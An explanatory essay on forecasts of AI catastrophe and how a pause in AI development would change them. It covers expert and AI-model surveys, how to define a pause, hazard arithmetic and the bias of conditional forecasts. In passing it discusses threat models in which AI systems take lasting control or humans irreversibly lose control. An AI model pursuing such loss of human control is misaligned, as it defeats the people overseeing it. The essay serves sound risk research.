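# Forecasts of catastrophic AI risk under a pause in AI development

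## Who is asked about AI catastrophe, and what they say before any pause is assumed

A probability of AI catastrophe is the estimated chance that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity, end the species, or permanently end human control of the future. In public debate it is called p(doom), which Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), explains as shorthand for a best guess. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, calls the term "suddenly mainstream" and quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%. Many people have given such an estimate, but far fewer have said how it would change under a pause, meaning a halt to the development of AI above some level of capability or computing power. A forecast that assumes a pause is called conditional, and one that assumes no particular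 policy is called unconditional.

A probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief. It can't be checked against a record of outcomes, as a weather forecaster's 30% chances of rain can, because no AI catastrophe has happened. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, observes that experts rely on best guesses because they lack empirical evidence, though he allows that these guesses may be the best evidence there is. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts such forecasting as an academic activity but opposes its use in policy, arguing that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs several of the largest forecasting exercises, defended the practice on practical grounds in an interview with Rodriguez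 and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He argued that people who make decisions about AI already rely on some forecast, and that writing it down lets others see where they disagree.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Most of the forecasting studies concern the risk of a global catastrophe, an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity (more than 800 million people at today's population), usually within five years. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Some events would be both, but a plague that killed a fifth of all people, after which the survivors rebuilt, would be only a global catastrophe. If AI systems took lasting control of the world without killing anyone, that would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one. The Forecasting Research Institute's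 2022 tournament counted a surviving population of 5,000 or fewer as extinction, according to *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023).

Some researchers use a much broader definition of catastrophe and report higher probabilities. A study by the University of Queensland (2026) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Under this definition, a cyberattack that killed no one would count if it caused large enough financial losses. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the study's 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to each have at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years. A separate panel of experts put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity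 by 2030 at 0.3%. Both estimates could be reported as "the risk of AI catastrophe", but they cover different outcomes, so the two groups might not disagree.

### How a pause became a practical question

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. Over 25,000 people signed within five weeks, according to Will Aldred of the forecasting platform Metaculus, but the pause did not happen. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of companies building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) made a milder request in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to use them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,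 signed and then went further, arguing in an essay that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models (quoted in Ferguson, 2026, *AIpocalypse Now*). On 30 November 2026, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans want to slow AI but not to stop it. These polls measure support for a pause, which doesn't show how likely people think a catastrophe is. A person may support a pause even if she puts the risk at 1%, or oppose one at 20% because she expects the pause to fail.

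### The respondents

Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge, but organisers differ considerably over who qualifies. For the 2022 tournament, two analysts sorted applicants by publications and work history, and a third person settled their disagreements. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute surveys repeatedly, draws on a wider range of fields. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered in late summer 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Economists and think-tank staff thus made up more than half of the respondents. A large 2023 survey instead went to researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

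Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record on short-run questions, mostly in politics and economics. Those questions ran for two years at most, so it is unclear how accurate their forecasts for 2100 are.

Members of the public are surveyed as a sample of the population, and their answers can depend heavily on the form of the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the chance of extinction as odds ("one in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's employees thought the format would affect experts less, since most of them already have settled views. The public is not always the most worried group. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median member of the public gave a 35% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100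 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%.

Traders on prediction markets are self-selected. They buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Abaluck (2026) points out in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* that this estimate is poor when few people trade. Markets on human extinction have a further problem, since people who bet on it could not collect if it happened.

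AI models are the newest respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports the median forecast of four of the highest-scoring models on a general capability index, with no more than one from each model family. Each model searches the web and reads sources before it answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers a single survey question without letting them search.

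### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was the first large attempt to have experts and superforecasters answer the same questions. More than 100 people forecast risks from nuclear weapons, engineered and natural disease, and AI, along with dozens of shorter-term questions. They worked in teams, explained their reasoning in writing and tried to change one another's minds. Because nobody could check a forecast for 2100, the organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would say.

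The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median superforecaster at 9%. For extinction, the figures were 6% and 1%. These figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics, but people often quote the extinction figures as if they were about AI. Karger himself slips into doing so at one point in his interview. For a catastrophe caused by AI alone, *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports 12% from the median expert and 2% from the median superforecaster. The median expert's estimate was therefore about twice the median superforecaster's for catastrophe from any cause, and six times as high for catastrophe from AI.

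Months of argument barely changed the forecasts. It is hard to determine why, partly because 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the two groups may also reflect who was recruited. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the gravest threats to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are best read as a record of opinion at that time.

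### The estimates side by side

The table gives medians, the middle answer when all answers are put in order. A few very high answers can pull the mean far above the median. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk found that their answers still ranged from 0% to 70% after excluding the most extreme tenth.

| Year | Who answered | Outcome in the question | Horizon | Median |
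|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tournament experts | AI causes the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | Same | 2100 | 2% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None stated | 5% |
| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, no cause named | 2100 | 25% |
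| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2050; 2100 | 2%; 5% |
| September 2026 | Four leading AI models | AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | 2050; 2100 | 6%; 12.3% |
| November 2026 | 241 AI models | Same as for the AI researchers | None stated | 10% |

The highest figure comes from people who attended the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the existential risk field. Before the event, 59 of them gave answers that they allowed the organisers to publish. These ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%. The question did not mention AI, and respondents read "disempowerment" in different ways. One put extinction itself below 10% and added that a disempowered humanity might still have a good future.

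The larger difficulty is selection, because people who think AI is probably safe seldom make a career of preventing AI catastrophe and do not get invited to such a summit. The comparison with AI researchers gives some idea of how much this matters. The researchers' estimate was a fifth of the leaders' median, even though their question was similarly worded and had no end date, which should if anything have raised their estimates. Two and a half years of rapid progress in AI and the open-ended cause may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it.

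Selection may also explain why the tournament's experts gave 12% by 2100 and LEAP's experts gave 5% for nearly the same event. The institute recruited a different set of people for LEAP, the later exercise. Readers might have expected the later figure to be higher, because AI advanced enormously between the two.

The four leading AI models are more pessimistic than the human panel. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the models as a group gave 6% by 2050, compared with the LEAP experts' 2%, and that individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. In Kauk's larger collection, nine in ten models gave figures between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human researchers give. This agreement should carry little weight, because the models learned from overlapping text that probably included the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations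 referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Their answers should not be counted as 241 independent opinions.

### What an unconditional number leaves out

Every figure in the table is unconditional, and nobody can work out from such a figure alone what its author thinks a pause would do. The reason is a matter of arithmetic. Write C for catastrophe. A consistent forecaster's overall probability is an average over the futures she considers possible, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

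P(C) = P(pause) × P(C | pause) + P(no pause) × P(C | no pause)

Suppose two forecasters both put the overall risk at 5% and the chance of a pause at 10%. One thinks the risk is 0.5% with a pause and 5.5% without. The other thinks it is 14% with a pause and 4% without, perhaps because she expects governments to act only once something has gone badly wrong. Weighted by the chance of a pause, both pairs of numbers average to 5%. A survey of overall risk would therefore record the same answer for both forecasters and miss their disagreement about how risk differs with and without a pause, which matters to a government considering one.

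Most published estimates give only an overall figure. LEAP's organisers also asked experts for the risk under slow and under rapid AI progress, and the answers for 2050 differed fivefold between the two scenarios. The slow-progress scenario is not equivalent to a pause, however, because progress can be slow without one.

A question about risk under a pause has to define the pause, so adding "if there is a pause" to an existing question is not enough. Abaluck argues that a conditional forecast should be as precise as a contract on a betting exchange. He says it must specify the condition, the outcome and its severity, the deadline, the population covered, and the role AI must play in causing the harm. In his example, a hypothetical future model is released without enhanced biological safeguards, and within a year an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people. The condition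 alone takes him several lines to write down, though it concerns only one company and one product. A pause would involve many companies and probably several governments, and forecasters who have different pauses in mind will give different answers even if they agree about the danger of AI.

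## What counts as a pause, and how its effect on risk is measured

People use the word "pause" for events of very different size. When Anthropic delayed its next main training run by six weeks or more, StanislavKrym (2026) described this on the forum LessWrong as a pause, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. But Amodei (2026), who announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called "stopping or pausing AI development" infeasible and undesirable there, and argued for slowing down instead.

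The length of a pause is a poor guide to how long it delays AI capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled the six-week delay and found that it puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research. Lifland expects that keeping this wait in place while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

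A strict pause stops development above the chosen level, for a set time or indefinitely, whereas a slowdown only makes the frontier advance more slowly. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes one true pause to the US government, under which companies might have to spend all their computing power on running existing models. Its other proposals are slowdowns, such as letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research.

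### What the condition has to fix

The most obvious part of a pause to define is who stops. In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all training runs* (2024), 85 forecasters put the chance of such an announcement before 2026 at 2.5%. Under Metaculus' criteria, which Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* reproduces, one company's announcement was enough, the runs had only to be "above a certain size", and the length of the pause did not matter. A company could have met these criteria by stopping for a week while its two rivals continued. Such an announcement is reasonable to forecast, but it would be almost useless as the condition in a question about catastrophe.

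A pause gains more time when more countries join, which is why Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a worldwide ban in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the United States and China with no enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

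The question also needs a threshold for the computing power used in training. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as many operations. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on computing power does not by itself stop progress, because developers can still improve their data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years under a fixed limit, a legal training run could match one that would have needed 243 times as many operations at the start. Scher and colleagues would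 therefore restrict research into AI algorithms as well.

A capability threshold would avoid the problem. Finke gives the example of a ban on systems that can copy themselves without human help, but notes that nobody has yet defined such abilities in a way that a determined developer could not get around. Operations are easier to count, though their number is a less accurate guide to danger.

Forecasters are most likely to differ in how long they imagine a pause lasting. The 2023 open letter called for six months. Finke recommends five years, with a possible two-year extension and a right to withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Scher and colleagues prepare for a pause lasting decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short to learn how to make a superintelligent system safe.

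What people are allowed to do during a pause can matter as much as its length, so forecasters asked only about "a one-year pause" may have different cases in mind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. The scenario runs from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control. A 12-month pause lowers that chance by 54.8 percentage points if the laboratory moves the freed computing power into safety research, but by only 12.3 points if all computing power goes to customers. Gan starts each pause in the best month for that pause, so the comparison partly reflects timing, and the inputs are judgments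 he borrowed, not measurements. When he makes safety research a quarter as productive, the reductions shrink to 20.8 and 6.4 points.

"Governments sign a ban" and "training stops" are separate conditions, because a ban may not be obeyed. Gan assumes that the laboratory always obeys. Finke assumes, more pessimistically, that countries cannot switch off one another's chips, so reputation is the main thing holding them to the agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that cheating becomes more dangerous as time passes. Countries accumulate computing power during a pause, so a secret project started late would take less time to reach the frozen frontier than one started early, and other countries would have less time to respond. A forecaster may therefore have good reason to trust a ban less in its tenth year than in its first.

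Finally, the forecaster has to know what happens if the pause ends. Finke warns that developers who expect a fixed-term ban to lapse could spend the time preparing for a burst of development. They would also have more chips. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, and a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even when safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory then crosses the later, more dangerous stages faster and spends less time at each. This result depends on the assumption that making an advance quickly is no more dangerous than making it slowly. If it is more dangerous, the faster progress could raise the risk.

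### A vague question and a specified one

Consider a question that an organiser might easily put in a survey:

> If there is a pause in AI development, what is the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050?

If a question doesn't define "a pause", forecasters who agree can appear to disagree. Suppose two forecasters both put the risk at 10% with no pause, 9.8% if American companies stop development for six months, and 4% if the whole world stops for ten years. If one takes "a pause" to mean the six-month halt and the other takes it to mean the ten-year halt, they will answer 9.8% and 4%, and will appear to disagree widely about whether pausing works. An undefined pause can also hide real disagreement, because someone who expects little from any pause but imagines a very long one may give the same answer as someone who expects a lot from pauses but imagines a short one.

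A specified version, which borrows the thresholds of Scher and colleagues, might read:

> Suppose that a ten-year agreement among all countries able to train a frontier AI model takes effect on 1 January 2028. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and research into better training methods for general-purpose AI. Runs of 10^22 to 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs, the use of existing models and safety research on those models remain legal. Assume that nobody breaks the ban before it expires on 31 December 2037, and that no other limit replaces it. What is the probability that, before the end of 2060, an event begins that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years and would not have done so without an AI system's actions or assistance?

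The forecaster then answers again, assuming that no country limits AI training before 2038, because calculating the pause's effect requires both answers.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the Clairvoyance Test, which a question passes if someone who had seen the future could say definitively whether the event had happened. The short question would fail because it is unclear what the organiser meant by a pause. The long question is much clearer, although it might still be hard to judge the role of AI in, say, a war between armies that both used it. Abaluck would accept a model as the cause if access to it was either indispensable to the harm or a substantial contributing factor, which is a looser standard and would give higher probabilities.

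A forecast about one precisely defined pause is of limited use for judging others. Abaluck thinks that forecasts of how a regulation would change the risk are in principle more useful than forecasts of the risk under current plans, but he bases his proposal on forecasts under current plans because forecasts of a regulation's effect depend so heavily on its details. The long question above is about one treaty that no government has proposed, and a government could learn little from the answer about a two-year ban with poor compliance. Assuming perfect compliance isolates the effect of stopping. A government deciding whether to sign also needs to know the effect of signing, and to estimate that, the organiser would have to remove the assumption and let forecasters judge how much cheating to expect.

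### Percentage points, relative risk and hazard

A forecaster's probability without the pause, P₀, and probability with it, P₁, can be compared in three common ways. The first is the drop in percentage points, P₀ − P₁. The second is the relative risk, P₁ / P₀, which is the share of the original probability that remains. The third compares cumulative hazards. These measures describe the effect of the pause only if the two imagined worlds are otherwise alike. Ordinary conditional forecasts do not ensure this, because governments are more likely to pause after something has gone wrong.

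A hazard rate is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding the monthly rates over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. It can exceed 1, unlike a probability, and the two are related by

P = 1 − e^(−H), or equivalently H = −ln(1 − P).

In an example from Gan, the hazard stays at 0.01 a month for twelve months. The cumulative hazard is 0.12, but the chance of a catastrophe is about 11%, because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe has happened yet. The difference is trivial when risk is low but becomes large as risk rises. A probability of 40% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.511, and a probability of 75% to 1.386.

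Suppose that some measure takes the risk from 75% to 40%, the figures in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, for a cap on risk. The cumulative hazard falls to 0.511 / 1.386, or about 0.37, of its original value. Now give the same belief about effectiveness to people who start from lower estimates. The safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 had a median of 25%, and the LEAP experts' median for 2050 was 2%. (The two groups answered about different outcomes, so the figures serve here only as starting points.)

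| Risk without the measure | Cumulative hazard without it | Cumulative hazard with it | Risk with it | Drop in points | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.386 | 0.511 | 40% | 35 | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.288 | 0.106 | about 10% | 15 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.007 | about 0.7% | 1.3 | 0.37 |

The three people whose forecasts drop by 35, 15 and 1.3 points agree about how well the policy works. Their drops differ because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Relative risk hides this agreement less than point drops do, but it still makes the policy look least effective for the most worried person. When the risk is 75%, several dangers may each be enough to cause a catastrophe, so removing one often leaves another that could cause one.

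The hazard ratio is therefore a good way to find out whether people disagree about a pause or about AI, provided that a low estimate means a weaker version of the same danger. But someone may arrive at 2% because she thinks there is about a 2.7% chance that the pessimists are entirely right, with a 75% risk, and otherwise no danger. A pause would then cut her 2% to 1.1%, which is 2.7% of the pessimists' 40%, and her relative risk of 0.53 would match theirs, while her hazard ratio would not. An organiser who wants to compare her with a pessimist has to ask how she arrived at the 2%.

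Percentage points are the right unit for deciding whether a pause is worth its economic cost. A drop of 1.3 points in the chance of an event that kills at least 800 million people saves at least ten million lives in expectation. A drop of 35 points saves at least 280 million. Two governments could agree on the hazard ratio and still reasonably choose differently if one of them thought the economic cost lay between those two benefits.

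### Postponed and averted risk

None of these measures shows whether a pause has removed a danger or only delayed it. Suppose superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, carries a 20% chance of catastrophe when it arrives and no danger before or after, and a pause delays its arrival from 2032 to 2042. The chance of catastrophe by 2035 falls from 20% to zero, but the chance by 2050 is still 20%.

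The result changes if people use the ten years to make the system safer. If their work reduces the hazard to 0.37 of its original value, as in the example above, the risk on arrival is about 8% instead of 20%. The forecast risk through 2035 still falls by 20 points, but the forecast risk through 2050 falls by 12. Those 12 points are averted risk, and the other 8 are postponed. If the work achieved nothing, all 20 points would be postponed, and the forecast risk through 2035 would still fall by 20 points.

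Postponement has some value, since everyone alive gets ten more years before facing the danger. Some advocates openly propose it. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready when it comes. People disagree about whether the delay would make the world any readier, and a forecast that stops at 2039 cannot settle the question because it ends before superintelligence would arrive under the plan.

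The example leaves out the risk that remains during a pause. Gan separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model from the danger of having the current one in use, which continues to accumulate during a pause. In his calculation, the risk falls from 75% to 40% when he treats the AI Futures Project's cap as a 12-month pause at the start of the dangerous period, with each month of safety research removing 8.3% of all later hazard. After a year, the later hazard has fallen from 1.386 to 0.493. The pause itself adds only 0.018, because the first models are not very dangerous, for a total of 0.511. During a late pause, the model in use would be dangerous. In Gan's scenario, a pause after about month 16 raises the risk unless the laboratory speeds up its safety research.

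A question about a pause should therefore cover enough time after the pause ends for developers to build the systems that people feared. For a ban that expires in 2037, a horizon of 2040 is too short and 2060 is more useful. Asking about two dates also helps. If a forecaster expects the pause to greatly reduce the risk by 2035 but barely reduce it by 2060, she thinks the pause mostly delays the risk. If she expects nearly as large a reduction by 2060, she thinks people will use the delay to make AI safer.

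An open-ended pause needs a different forecast horizon. Scher and colleagues set no expiry date for their ban and would lift it only when certain conditions are met, such as a consensus on safety methods. The ban could still be in force in 2050 or 2060, so a low estimate of risk by either date might mean only that the risk had been delayed. An organiser could instead ask for the probability of a catastrophe within 15 years of the ban's end, and the probability that the ban ends this century.

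## Why a conditional probability is not the effect of a pause

A forecast may not measure the effect of a pause, even if it specifies the pause carefully and covers its aftermath. A forecaster who hears "if there is a pause" will think of the worlds in which one happens, and those worlds differ from the rest in other ways. Governments may have acted because an AI incident frightened them, or because China and the United States were already on good terms. Either circumstance would change the risk of catastrophe even if nobody paused.

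An ordinary conditional forecast gives P(C | pause), the probability of catastrophe given that a pause is observed. A government deciding whether to pause needs P(C | do(pause)), the probability of catastrophe if someone imposes a pause regardless of circumstances. The causal effect of a pause is the difference between P(C | do(no pause)) and P(C | do(pause)).

The probability of a disaster given a pause can differ greatly from the pause's effect on that probability, as an example in *Introducing Decision Forecasts* shows. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. Its forecast was 62% if the United States legislated a pause in frontier training before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. If the difference were the effect of the law, pausing would make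 a disaster almost eight times as likely. But the model attributed the difference to the circumstances in which the law might pass. It estimated a 1.5% chance of passage, and reasoned that a Republican Congress and a president keen on rapid AI development would change course within weeks only after a severe shock, which would also make large damages likely. FutureSearch considers this a well-reasoned answer to the wrong question. The question as described also does not require the damage to come after the law, so the shock that led to the law could itself be the disaster.

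### A pause that helps but looks harmful

The same thing can happen with less extreme numbers, even if the forecaster makes no mistake. Suppose the world has a 40% chance of being alarming and a 60% chance of being calm, and the forecaster does not yet know which it is. Governments pause in 30% of alarming worlds and 10% of calm ones. (Forecasters at one workshop likewise expected a warning shot, a harmful AI incident short of catastrophe, to make limits on computing power more likely.) Without a pause, the risk of catastrophe is 30% in an alarming world and 5% in a calm one. A pause cuts the risk by a third in both, to 20% and 3.33%.

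| World | Share of all worlds | Risk of catastrophe | Share of all worlds that end in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming, with a pause | 0.40 × 0.30 = 12% | 20% | 2.4% |
| Calm, with a pause | 0.60 × 0.10 = 6% | 3.33% | 0.2% |
| Alarming, no pause | 0.40 × 0.70 = 28% | 30% | 8.4% |
| Calm, no pause | 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% | 5% | 2.7% |

A pause happens in 12% + 6% = 18% of worlds, and 2.4% + 0.2% = 2.6% of worlds have both a pause and a catastrophe. The conditional forecasts are therefore

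P(C | pause) = 2.6 / 18 = 14.4%

P(C | no pause) = (8.4 + 2.7) / (28 + 54) = 11.1 / 82 = 13.5%

Someone who compared these two figures would conclude that pausing makes matters slightly worse. To find out what imposing a pause would do, the forecaster has to keep the alarming and calm worlds in their original proportions:

P(C | do(pause)) = 0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 3.33% = 10%

P(C | do(no pause)) = 0.40 × 30% + 0.60 × 5% = 15%

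Imposing the pause would prevent a third of all catastrophes. The conditional forecasts don't show this because they compare different mixtures of worlds. Two thirds of the worlds with a pause are alarming (12 out of 18), compared with about a third of the worlds without one (28 out of 82). The risk in the worlds with a pause would have been 21.7% without it. The pause lowers that risk to 14.4%, which is still higher than the 13.5% risk in the worlds without a pause, because most of those worlds are calm.

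### A pause that fails but looks helpful

The bias is in the opposite direction if pauses happen mainly where countries already cooperate. Suppose this time that a pause has no effect on the risk of catastrophe, and that relations between the leading AI powers are equally likely to be good or bad. The chance that they agree to a pause is 30% if relations are good and 10% if relations are bad. The risk of catastrophe is 4% when relations are good, because governments share warnings and do not race, and 20% when relations are bad.

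Good relations prevail in 15 of every 20 worlds with a pause, and in 35 of every 80 without one. The conditional forecasts are

P(C | pause) = (15 × 4% + 5 × 20%) / 20 = 8%

P(C | no pause) = (35 × 4% + 45 × 20%) / 80 = 13%

The pause appears to cut the risk by more than a third, but imposing it would leave the risk at 12%. A harmful pause could also appear to reduce the risk. If pausing raised the risk by half in both kinds of world, for instance by pushing development into secret projects, the forecast with a pause would be 12%, still below the 13% without one, even though imposing the pause would raise the risk from 12% to 18%.

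An event can look good in a conditional forecast because of what would have to happen first, as the 2004 US presidential election shows. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) examines markets that forecast the Democrats' share of the vote for each possible nominee. In late January the forecast was 55% if the party nominated John Edwards and 50% if it nominated John Kerry, so Edwards looked like the stronger candidate. But he was behind, with only a 15% chance of the nomination. To win it he would have needed an excellent campaign or a shift in public sympathy towards his message, and either would also have helped him in November. The party could not have got 55% of the vote simply by choosing him.

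No standard correction will turn a conditional forecast into a causal one, because the bias can run in either direction. An emergency law passed by one country probably reflects alarm more than good international relations, which makes the pause look worse than it is. A treaty that depends on years of negotiation and mutual inspection may be a sign of good relations, which would make the pause look better than it is. Many pauses would involve some of both, and a reader who sees only the two conditional probabilities cannot tell which bias is larger.

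### The dispute over decision markets

Economists encountered this problem before anyone asked about AI pauses. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed using markets to advise on decisions, an idea he later named futarchy when applied to government. Traders bet on an outcome, such as a company's share price, and get their money back if the company does not make a certain decision. A board could compare the market's price if it fires the chief executive with the price if it keeps her. Hanson recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he recognised from the start that such prices could mislead, a problem he calls decision selection bias. According to his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, the bias arises only if traders expect the decision maker to use information the traders lack.

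The alarming and calm worlds meet this condition. The forecaster does not know today which world she is in, but the government will know when it decides whether to pause. If both had the same information, she would learn nothing new from the government's choice, and the conditional and causal forecasts would be the same.

Others argued that the problem was more general than Hanson allowed. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, contends that these markets estimate non-causal probabilities, so a society that governed by them could make the wrong decision. In 2022, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight used a climate treaty as an example in *Prediction market does not imply causation*. People might demand the treaty only after rising emissions had caused frightening weather. Emissions would then be more likely to go up in worlds with the treaty than in those without it,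 even if the treaty had no effect on them. Dynomight also cited a play-money market on the war in Ukraine. Its prices implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone, and 5.4% if it did not. Some or all of that gap could be the effect of a no-fly zone, but a declaration would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought.

Conditional probabilities can mislead even when the market makes the decision, so that no official's hidden knowledge or temperament can influence it. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* shows this with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin landing heads, and the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Coin A is more likely to land heads,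 but a trader should pay more for a bet on coin B. If other traders discover that coin B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and she will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and she will get her money back. Dynomight also proves that no payout rule can fix this as long as the market cancels bets whenever the final price is too low.

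Bolton Bailey turned the example into a real market in which the organiser revealed the nature of coin B a day before the close. Before then, traders bid coin B far above coin A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the closing prices were correct. Hanson accepts that prices can be badly biased in such cases. He attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price but before someone decides. He recommends announcing the moment of decision, using the prices from just before it, and letting people who know what the decision maker knows trade. If the date is uncertain, he would hold a new market before each possible date and include waiting as an option. He also argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that the problem is rare, because the example in which it reverses the market's advice is a worst case he constructed deliberately.

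Hanson's advice suits a board that will decide within days better than it suits forecasts about a pause. If people are surveyed today about a pause before 2030, alarming evidence could arrive in the years between the forecast and the decision, which is the order he warns against. The officials who would decide may also have classified intelligence or confidential reports from AI companies that they are unlikely to reveal by trading.

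*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes the claim that the bias is rare when the market itself decides. Its example is a stimulus package that would soften a coming recession. If traders believe that the market would approve the package only when a recession is near, they bid as though approval means hard times, so the market can reject a helpful policy. The belief sustains itself, because a trader who ignores it loses money. The evidence that this happens in practice is thin. The essay cites an internal market at Ford that was too optimistic about possible car features, but describes this evidence as circumstantial. This self-sustaining version of the bias matters less for forecasts about a pause, because they only advise governments. But a pause, like the stimulus package, is a policy that people adopt when they expect trouble.

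### Ways to ask for the effect

The simplest remedy is to ask directly for the causal effect. FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine advising a decision maker who will act soon, and to forecast the result of each option as a separate hypothetical, including how other people would react. It limits the method to cases where a single person decides, supplies the relevant background, decides soon and cannot easily reverse the decision. When a condition fails, the forecaster tends to start reasoning about how the decision came about. A grant to a charity usually meets all four conditions, but a legislative pause involves hundreds of politicians and could be repealed. FutureSearch says it has not fixed its own pause example.

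It is also hard to check whether a forecaster has done as asked. Nobody can observe the same world both with and without a pause, so no later event can show which causal forecast was right. FutureSearch judges its method partly by reading the forecaster's explanations. This check is sensible, since the explanation revealed the problem with the 62%, but a forecaster can give a purely causal argument and still be wrong about the effect.

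An organiser could instead ask forecasters to suppose that governments impose a surprise pause, perhaps next month, for reasons unrelated to any danger from AI. A forecaster who accepts this has no reason to infer that something terrible has happened. But she may find it so implausible that she invents a reason anyway, and Claude Opus 5 inferred a shock because a pause within weeks seemed so unlikely. The stipulation may also make the pause weaker, because governments acting for unrelated reasons would probably enforce it less strictly than governments that had just lived through an AI disaster. An estimate of the surprise pause's effect could therefore be too low for the pause that people expect.

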